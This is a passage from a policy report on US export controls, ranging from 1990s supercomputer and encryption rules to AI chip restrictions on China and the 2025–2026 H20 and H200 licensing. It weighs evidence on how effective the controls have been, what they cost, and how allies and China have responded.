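| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians |
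| February 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilians |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The rise amounts to a doubling about every ten months over the eight years to 2002. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

In October 2000, officials said in the Federal Register (2000) that 28,000 MTOPS was a "realistic and enforceable" level for controls because computers up to that speed were so widely available. Two months later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India. The rules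 controlled single machines, so a buyer who could not get a licence for one large computer could buy many small ones and link them.

The auditors questioned the government's case for relaxing the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 relaxation lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The later rise in the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from an industry coalition. The White House justified it by predicting that machines of that power would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a computer. The Commerce Department had met with industry and looked at company websites, but had not carried out the formal study of foreign supply that its regulations provide for.

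The agencies also disagreed about how far clusters could replace a supercomputer. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable, while a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Controls that buyers can evade with effort still slow them down, and American manufacturers had an interest in calling the controls useless.

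Some buyers evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers after Washington refused several licences, and a Chinese military institute got a Sun machine through a Hong Kong distributor. Congress responded to such worries in 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice of sales to about 50 countries of any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials to check each computer after delivery. By January 2002 officials were about 700 checks behind, partly because the list included machines that no longer needed controlling. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repeal.

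Supercomputer controls therefore continued after officials who ran them had lost confidence in them. Industry came to tolerate the controls because the rising threshold meant that few exports still needed a licence. The government issued 395 computer licences in one year of the mid-1990s, whereas the Department of Commerce approved 13 in fiscal year 2005.

In 2006 the government adopted a more discriminating measure, agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about 40 states that maintains common lists of goods to control but leaves licensing decisions to each state. A computer's score is the number of trillions of high-precision calculations it can perform per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind that Cray used, and by 0.3 for others. Computers scoring above 0.75 needed a licence, so the limit was about 0.83 trillion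 calculations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a cluster of ordinary processors. According to the Federal Register, officials chose this level partly because China already had clusters among the world's fastest computers. But for countries accused of supporting terrorism, which had a separate entry on the US list, officials only converted the existing threshold into the new unit, leaving it at about the power of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985.

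The measure is still in use. In *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit from 29 to 70, citing demand from banks, hospitals and genetic researchers, and expected to have to raise it again within a few years. This did not loosen the controls on AI chips, which the bureau had placed under separate entries in October 2022.

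### Encryption and the right to publish

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed its export as if it were a weapon, because American intelligence agencies depend on reading foreign communications. Companies could generally sell only weak versions abroad, with keys of 40 binary digits. That allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found the right one for a test message in eight days by trying keys on a collection of workstations. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-digit keys sold in the United States were far beyond such a search.

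The rules also covered code that nobody was selling. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department replied that he needed a licence to publish the program, instructions in plain English and even his scientific paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

In December 1996 the government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the new rules let Bernstein print his encryption program in a book without a licence, but not put it on a website open to foreigners. This distinction hindered scientists but did not keep the method from foreign intelligence services, which worried the government most, because they could buy the book and type in the program.

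Officials could refuse an applicant a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result. Two of the three appeal judges held that this was an unconstitutional licensing system for scientific expression. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, as mathematicians write equations. The third judge dissented because he thought the main function of such code was to control a computer.

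Human Rights Watch and the National Association of Manufacturers signed the same brief supporting Bernstein. Companies argued that foreign competitors would supply strong encryption if Americans could not, so the controls cost them sales without denying it to anyone. Academics objected to having to ask permission to publish. Bernstein submitted statements to the court from Peter Junger, a law professor who had held back his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Philip Zimmermann, whom prosecutors had investigated for publishing an encryption program.

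In September 1999 the full court withdrew the ruling for Bernstein and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Before the court could rehear it, the government changed the rules again. From January 2000 companies could sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. The appeal court sent the case back, and in 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The litigation left no binding appeal ruling that would stop a government from imposing such controls again.

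For years, encryption controls kept strong protection out of mass-market products sold abroad. This weakened the privacy of ordinary foreign customers, while a determined adversary could still get the mathematics from a library. By almost any moral standard, the harm outweighed the benefit, which helps explain why people who agreed on little else opposed the controls.

### Intrusion software

In the third case, human rights groups supported the aim. European companies had sold hacking tools to governments that used them to spy on dissidents, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control such tools. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade a device's defences and either extract data or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The control covered the systems used to produce or deliver intrusion software and the know-how for developing it, but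 not the software itself.

The controls on intrusion software also covered much of the work of defending computers, because the drafters had defined the software by what it does, and a security tester's code does much the same as an attacker's. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally proves it by writing a short piece of code that exploits it, then privately tells the manufacturer how the code works. If the manufacturer is abroad, the researcher is exporting know-how for developing intrusion software. Published information was exempt, but publishing a flaw before the manufacturer has fixed it would help criminals.

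The United States was slow to adopt the text. In August 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) promised a separate rule for September, but a draft appeared only in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and most of the more than 200 comments on it were hostile. Google said it might need thousands of licences because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws every day. The bureau abandoned the draft, and in 2016 the government decided to renegotiate the international text.

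In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted know-how shared to report a security flaw or respond to a cyberattack. The United States adopted the narrower control in a 2021 rule, with further exceptions. The 2015 US draft never came into force, so nobody learned whether it would have stopped sales to repressive governments. It failed only because the people it would have burdened did not accept it, and the negotiators were able to fix much of the problem by exempting those people's work.

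### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

AI chips are easier to restrict than any of these technologies. Bernstein could put his invention in a book, and C-DAC could buy its processors off the shelf, but a developer who cannot get Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers. Building a rival also costs much more. India appropriated $10 million for its supercomputer, whereas The Cairo Review puts the full cost of developing GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at over $100 million, not including the cost of designing a chip or building a factory to make it.

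Small-scale smuggling also matters less for AI chips than it did for earlier computers. Sixteen diverted computers were useful to a Russian weapons laboratory, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. A buyer could still cluster weaker chips, but would need about 33,000 chips just under the current US threshold to match the raw speed of 10,000 H100s, and would lose further time passing data between them.

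A model stored as a file, however, is more like the encryption program Snuffle than a Cray supercomputer, and a law against publishing it would revive the dispute over whether code is speech. The GAO's findings also suggest that officials should not rely on manufacturers to tell them when a chip threshold is out of date. A buyer that is refused a licence may respond as India did, by building its own technology, which licence conditions would not cover.

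Chip controls differ from these earlier controls most in who can challenge them. The appeal judges stressed that they were protecting Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him. The security researchers who defeated the 2015 draft included many Americans, and their own government had to answer them. A foreign university that cannot obtain AI chips lacks that standing, and its most powerful ally in Washington is probably the company that wants to sell it the chips.

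## The controls on China since 2022: effects, costs and retaliation

Earlier American restrictions on chip sales to China mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 BIS extended them to the whole country, and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Four years after the 2022 controls, there is reasonable evidence of how they have affected China's supply of compute and what they have cost, but much less evidence of whether they have made anyone safer.

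### What the three rules denied

| Rule | What BIS newly restricted |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips, and computers containing them; goods for supercomputers in China; some chipmaking tools; help from Americans to China's advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | AI chips that had escaped the first limits; sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries; more chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need; further chipmaking tools, including many made abroad with American technology |

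In the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computers to plan military operations, jam enemy signals and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI to watch its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The Bureau applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications.

Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept it outside the 2022 limits. The 2023 rule changed the limits to cover it. The third rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), aimed mainly at China's ability to make its own chips. It extended American jurisdiction to some foreign tools merely because they contained chips that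 nobody could have produced without American technology.

### Why a military aim led to a ban on civilian buyers

By 2022 BIS had already listed 28 Chinese organisations over concerns about their supercomputing or military work. The new rule covered every buyer in China. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry so that the army benefits from civilian inventions. Older controls mostly applied when a seller knew that a customer planned a forbidden use. BIS argued that fusion had made such plans much harder to detect, so it required a licence even where the seller could not tell what the goods were for.

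This argument is serious because a seller in California can't follow a chip around a Chinese data centre, and the Chinese government has no interest in helping. But it makes missing information a reason to refuse, and a harmless buyer can do little to supply that information. BIS said in 2023 that it had chosen "focused" controls to avoid impairing civilian trade. The controls covered only a few products, but for those products a cancer hospital faced the same presumption of denial as a missile laboratory.

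In 2022, BIS made an exception for chip factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, reviewing their applications for chipmaking tools case by case. Officials could therefore distinguish between buyers in China when they trusted the owners. They offered Chinese-owned civilian companies no comparable way to earn that trust, such as accepting inspections.

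One commenter also told the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. The bureau conceded that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced ones. Military-civil fusion is therefore a better reason to refuse an order for 50,000 chips, which could equip a weapons programme, than an order for eight. Small orders still carry some risk, because a middleman can combine them.

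### How much compute China has

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100.

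Epoch AI estimated smuggled chips separately. It found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Since much smuggling goes unnoticed, it put the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 per cent confidence and a median of 660,000. If China's legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million, as these figures imply, smuggling could have added anywhere from roughly 25 to 130 per cent to it, so the estimate leaves wide uncertainty about how well the controls were enforced.

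| Estimate of diverted chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 290,000 | about 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median: 660,000 | about 1.9 million | 35% |
| High: 1.6 million | about 2.8 million | 57% |

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs data can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

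*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports two further estimates. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and compute rented from Western companies, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated 2.8 million from the computing power that Chinese AI services seem to need. The colleague admitted to guessing a lot and thought both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

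Even the high estimates leave China far behind the United States, but that doesn't prove that the controls are the cause. China's share would also have fallen if American companies had simply spent more on data centres. The smuggling is better evidence that the controls limit China's supply of chips, since people would hardly take legal risks to obtain hundreds of thousands of them if they could buy enough openly.

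The effect of the controls also depends on which chips the rules forbid at a given time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent relaxation of the US rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This gap measures how much performance is off limits under the rules, not how many chips China has.

### What China can make for itself

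Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the US figure of 6.89 million.

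Factories are the main obstacle. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to make AI processors with older machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips on each silicon wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At that rate, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

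Chinese state media are more optimistic. The Global Times reported that SMIC's monthly capacity rose from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September 2026. But that figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it is weak evidence about AI processors. The same article quotes a Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, who agrees that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

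### How far Chinese models lag

Xiang also told the newspaper that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", because large training clusters cost so much. Chip controls are only one possible reason for the gap. Chinese developers may also differ from American ones in skill, data and how much they rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The gap is therefore weaker evidence of the controls' effect than a count of chips, though it is closer to what the controls are meant to affect.

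Critics of the controls usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models rivalled American ones at much lower cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek succeeded by using memory better and training on artificial data rather than by having the most advanced chips, and that controls on hardware no longer keep up with the technology. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used H800s. These were among the world's best chips for calculation, and DeepSeek's suppliers could sell them legally until late 2023. Its success suggests that the first rule had a large gap, but is weaker evidence of what happens when that gap is closed.

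More efficient training methods weaken the controls less when the aim is to preserve a lead than when it is to stop an army from building a particular weapon. Suppose Chinese researchers find a method that halves the compute needed to train a model. If they publish it, American developers can use it too and, having more chips, stay ahead. But if the weapon takes a certain amount of computing to build, each such discovery reduces that amount and brings the weapon nearer. BIS has given both aims for the controls. They are better suited to preserving a lead, but that aim is harder to justify to the people the controls burden.

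### What the controls cost American suppliers

The most careful study of costs is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It tracks American companies from three years before BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list to three years after, and compares them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

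They also measured share prices from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after, and subtracted the movement that standard stock-market models would predict. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, the 156 affected suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent of their value. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms.

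The suppliers did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries during those three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with such customers and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted firms would pass goods on to listed ones, or that BIS would list them next. This is some of the best available evidence of overcompliance, and it suggests that even a narrow control aimed at named companies can cut off many others.

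The study covers the listing of companies, not the countrywide chip rules, and its share-price data end in 2022. The $130 billion is a loss of market value, which reflects investors' fears about future profits as well as lost sales. Since 2022 the AI boom has brought Nvidia many more customers, so its case may be quite different from that of a supplier of telephone parts in 2019.

Many in the industry worry more about research than about share prices, because American companies use part of their Chinese revenue to develop the next generation of chips. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that China bought 31.4 per cent of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and that American firms supplied 53.4 per cent of that market, or about a sixth of world sales. CSIS describes a worst-case "death spiral" in which lower sales reduce research, which lowers sales further. But the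 New York Fed study found no significant fall in the affected companies' capital spending, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites another CSIS analysis, of thirty firms, that found no harm to innovation.

Larger estimates come from models of hypothetical events. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, simulates several degrees of separation between the American and Chinese chip industries. It estimates that if all sales to China stopped at once, American firms would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research by 24 per cent. Only $9 billion of those sales would go to mainland Chinese firms, while $62 billion would go to companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan. If that is roughly right, the United States would lose the revenue and China would still get most of the chips, unless those countries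 restricted their sales too.

### Who pays in China and elsewhere

The New York Fed researchers found 732 Chinese entities on the lists, 235 of them universities and other institutions. Companies that BIS listed found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from non-American ones, so they were rarely left without supplies. The containment paper concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain by making powerful chips harder to obtain.

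Ordinary users in China have not lost access to AI. The Global Times cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. For most of them, the controls probably mean a somewhat weaker or slower service. The harm to civilians may well be modest, but the evidence for that is thin. Neither the user estimate nor a study of share prices would capture a research project that a hospital never started because it could not get chips.

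Controls on chipmaking tools can hurt people far from the dispute over AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics. The machines that print them can also, with effort, print AI chips. The Hindustan Times analysis warns that a ban on most of these machines would stop China from expanding this production and would tighten supply. Drivers in countries such as Brazil could then pay more for a car.

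### The Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The United States could not have restricted chipmaking tools effectively on its own. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines and most of the older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment.

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, American officials had no legal power to block the first sale, so they showed Dutch leaders an intelligence assessment and the export licence lapsed. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both adopted controls on more tools. In September 2024 the Dutch government replaced Washington as the licensing authority for two older ASML models. Washington secured this cooperation through persuasion and some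 pressure, and each parliament could still hold its own ministers responsible.

It was also slow and incomplete. Chinese chipmakers bought as many of the older machines as they could, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. So American companies lost business to companies in allied countries, while the Chinese factories kept running.

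Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end this difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would forbid sales of advanced deep-ultraviolet machines anywhere in China and write into law a presumption of denial for five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The Senate version would allow up to 90 more days, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

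The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also feared for European industry, and the European Commission also opposed the bill. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a Chinese state news report, quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament in November 2026: "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." He also complained that Washington was allowing very advanced AI chips into China while demanding more restraint from its allies, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on an investors' website.

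That last complaint is hard to answer. A government that asks an ally to give up a fifth of a leading company's revenue for common security should at least bear a similar burden itself. The bill's supporters have a fair point about servicing, since a control that binds only American firms costs them money and changes little in China. But this is a reason to negotiate equal rules, and it doesn't justify one ally's legislature setting the terms and the deadline for another's.

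In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as a concession, foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The bill had not yet become law.

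### China's complaint and its retaliation

China challenged the first controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. One of trade law's security exceptions covers goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly", so a case about AI chips would probably depend on military-civil fusion again. China would have to argue that chips for an online shop are not military supplies, and the United States would reply that nobody can tell whether they are. American officials said the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Even a Chinese victory might change nothing, because the United States could stall the ruling by appealing. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

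Beijing also restricted exports of essential materials whose supply it dominates. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after the third American rule took effect, it banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Some car factories far from China soon ran short of magnets and had to stop work.

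The dispute grew much worse that autumn. In late September BIS extended its restrictions on listed firms to companies at least half owned by them. Ten days later China announced controls on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and said it would consider licences for the most advanced chips case by case. The controls closely resembled the American foreign direct product rules in form. A factory in Taiwan already subject to American law would have had to comply with Chinese law as well.

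The two presidents agreed a truce on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended its new ownership rule, both for a year. The April licences stayed in place. The United States had insisted that its chip controls were a security measure and not open to bargaining, yet it had now suspended a related rule as part of a deal.

After the first rule, one commenter had warned BIS about retaliation. BIS answered that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. That position is reasonable when the retaliation falls on the government's own citizens, but less so when it harms a magnet buyer in Germany or India, whose government had no part in the decision. Any judgement of whether the controls are proportionate has to count those losses, even though China chose to inflict them, because American officials could foresee them.

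### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that tighter restrictions would speed up the development of competing technology in China. The Global Times quotes analysts who expect a halt in Nvidia's sales to have the same effect. Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. BIS wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. These sources all have an interest in the answer, since ASML wants to sell machines, Chinese state media want the controls to look futile, and BIS wants to avoid blame for creating a competitor.

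BIS is right about Beijing's ambition. China set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of the three rules. But that ambition was not enough while Chinese companies preferred foreign suppliers. A chipmaker that bought an inferior local tool would have fallen behind rivals that bought American ones. The controls removed the option of buying American, and so gave local toolmakers customers that years of official encouragement had not.

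The figures fit this explanation. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein brokerage estimate reported by the Hindustan Times. Subsidies probably account for part of the rise. The New York Fed study gives more direct evidence because it follows particular companies and finds that, after BIS listed them, they took on new Chinese suppliers. BIS noted in 2024 that China was responding to the restrictions by paying for research, building more factories and funding toolmakers.

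The controls have probably increased China's effort to become self-sufficient, but they may not have brought success any closer, because they also deny China the machines it would learn from and use in the meantime. A ban on chips alone gives Chinese factories a captive market and leaves them free to buy the equipment to serve it. The United States and its allies came close to this between 2022 and 2024, when Chinese firms stocked up on deep-ultraviolet machines. A ban on both chips and chipmaking tools leaves China with strong demand for its own chips but little ability to make them, at least for some years.

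How much a faster Chinese effort matters depends on when the danger is greatest. In a hypothetical case, China would match the best foreign chips by 2042 without controls and by 2037 with them. The controls would leave China short of compute for about a decade, then make it fully independent five years early. Someone who thinks the next five years of AI development are the most dangerous would accept that exchange, but someone who expects a rivalry lasting half a century might not, because after 2037 the United States could no longer influence China by withholding chips or by offering them in return for restraint.

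## The H20 and H200 sales: whether a restriction lasts at home

In 2025 the United States began offering AI chips to China again, in exchange for money and trade concessions rather than restraint in AI. The 2022 controls remained in place, but President Trump's administration repeatedly changed which chips they barred from sale to Chinese buyers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
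| July 2025 | It allows them again |
| August 2025 | It announces that it will take 15 per cent of the sales |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump offers China the much faster H200, with 25 per cent for the government |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS replaces the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia reports that it has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

### From the H20 to the H200

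Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule cut them off from the H800. The H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at AI calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. That puts the H20's total processing performance (TPP) at about 2,400, half the main US threshold. But the H20 has fast memory, which helps it run a finished model for many users.

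When the H20 returned to the market, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that it far outperformed anything Huawei could produce. He proposed a moving limit that would let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best China can make in quantity. Such a limit would deny Huawei a captive market while giving Chinese developers little they didn't already have. It would also depend on a reliable estimate of Chinese production, which officials were arguing about within months.

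The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory. Trump said selling it would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the China Select Committee (2025) replied that Huawei was making up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The CloudMatrix uses 384 chips, compared with 72 in the NVL72.

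The production forecast now looks too high. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls. That was up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but still well short of a rate of several million a year.

### The conditions of January 2026

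The January rule covers the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and slower chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a seller must put American orders first, have an American laboratory test a sample, and check the buyer and its customers. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and show that its exports will not take factory capacity away from equally advanced chips for American buyers.

The laboratory can establish that a chip is no faster than the seller claims, but not who will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies largely on information about users that the seller gets from the buyer. BIS may check this information by any method it likes, but the rule gives American officials no right to enter a Chinese data centre. In 2022 BIS justified a countrywide ban by arguing that China's policy of military-civil fusion made military uses too hard to detect. In the January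 rule, BIS did not mention that policy or explain why a seller's certificate could now solve the problem.

The rule also limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the aggregate TPP of the same chip that American customers have received since it went on sale. Suppose American customers have received 600,000 H200s:

- At a TPP of 15,832 each, those chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 billion.
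- Half of that is 4.75 billion, so sellers may export 300,000 H200s.
- If American customers then switch to newer models and buy only 40,000 more H200s, the limit rises by 20,000, to 320,000.

The limit never falls, because the count of American sales is cumulative. The limit applies to each model separately, so American sales of AMD's chip create a second allowance. A model that sold well in the United States can go to China in larger numbers than one that sold badly, though it is no less dangerous there. The cap protects an American lead in each model, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power a Chinese weapons programme could use.

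TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so each chip has to go there before it goes to China. American customs officials collect a 25 per cent import duty on the way, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains.

### What the government approved and what China received

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the approved chips could have increased its total by nearly half. To export them all within the cap,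 Nvidia and AMD would have needed to supply American customers with at least 1.76 million chips of the same models.

The approvals had led to few H200 deliveries by July, however. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, testified that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

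Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If they were all H200s at an invented price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report.

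The argument that selling H200s would keep China dependent on American technology is hard to defend if Beijing turns the chips away. Beijing could also let in enough chips to relieve a shortage and still reserve most of the market for Huawei.

The approvals also raised doubts about the screening of buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, and a company that supplies an army may still provide mostly civilian services. But the government was licensing companies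 it had publicly linked to the Chinese military to buy chips that it had recently considered too dangerous to sell even to civilian buyers in China.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, also alleged that two other companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smugglers. New York Times reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses. The released records do not show whether either company received any chips.

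The Commerce Department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which had added significant security requirements. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. In 2021, when the same committee published approvals worth almost $103 billion for sales to Huawei and SMIC, BIS warned that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing, as Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports. BIS was right that a licence total reveals little about deliveries, but secrecy has drawbacks too. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, had asked in December 2025 for every H200 approval to be disclosed within 48 hours, but the public had to wait until November 2026, when Nvidia was already in political trouble.

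### Who wanted the sales and who opposed them

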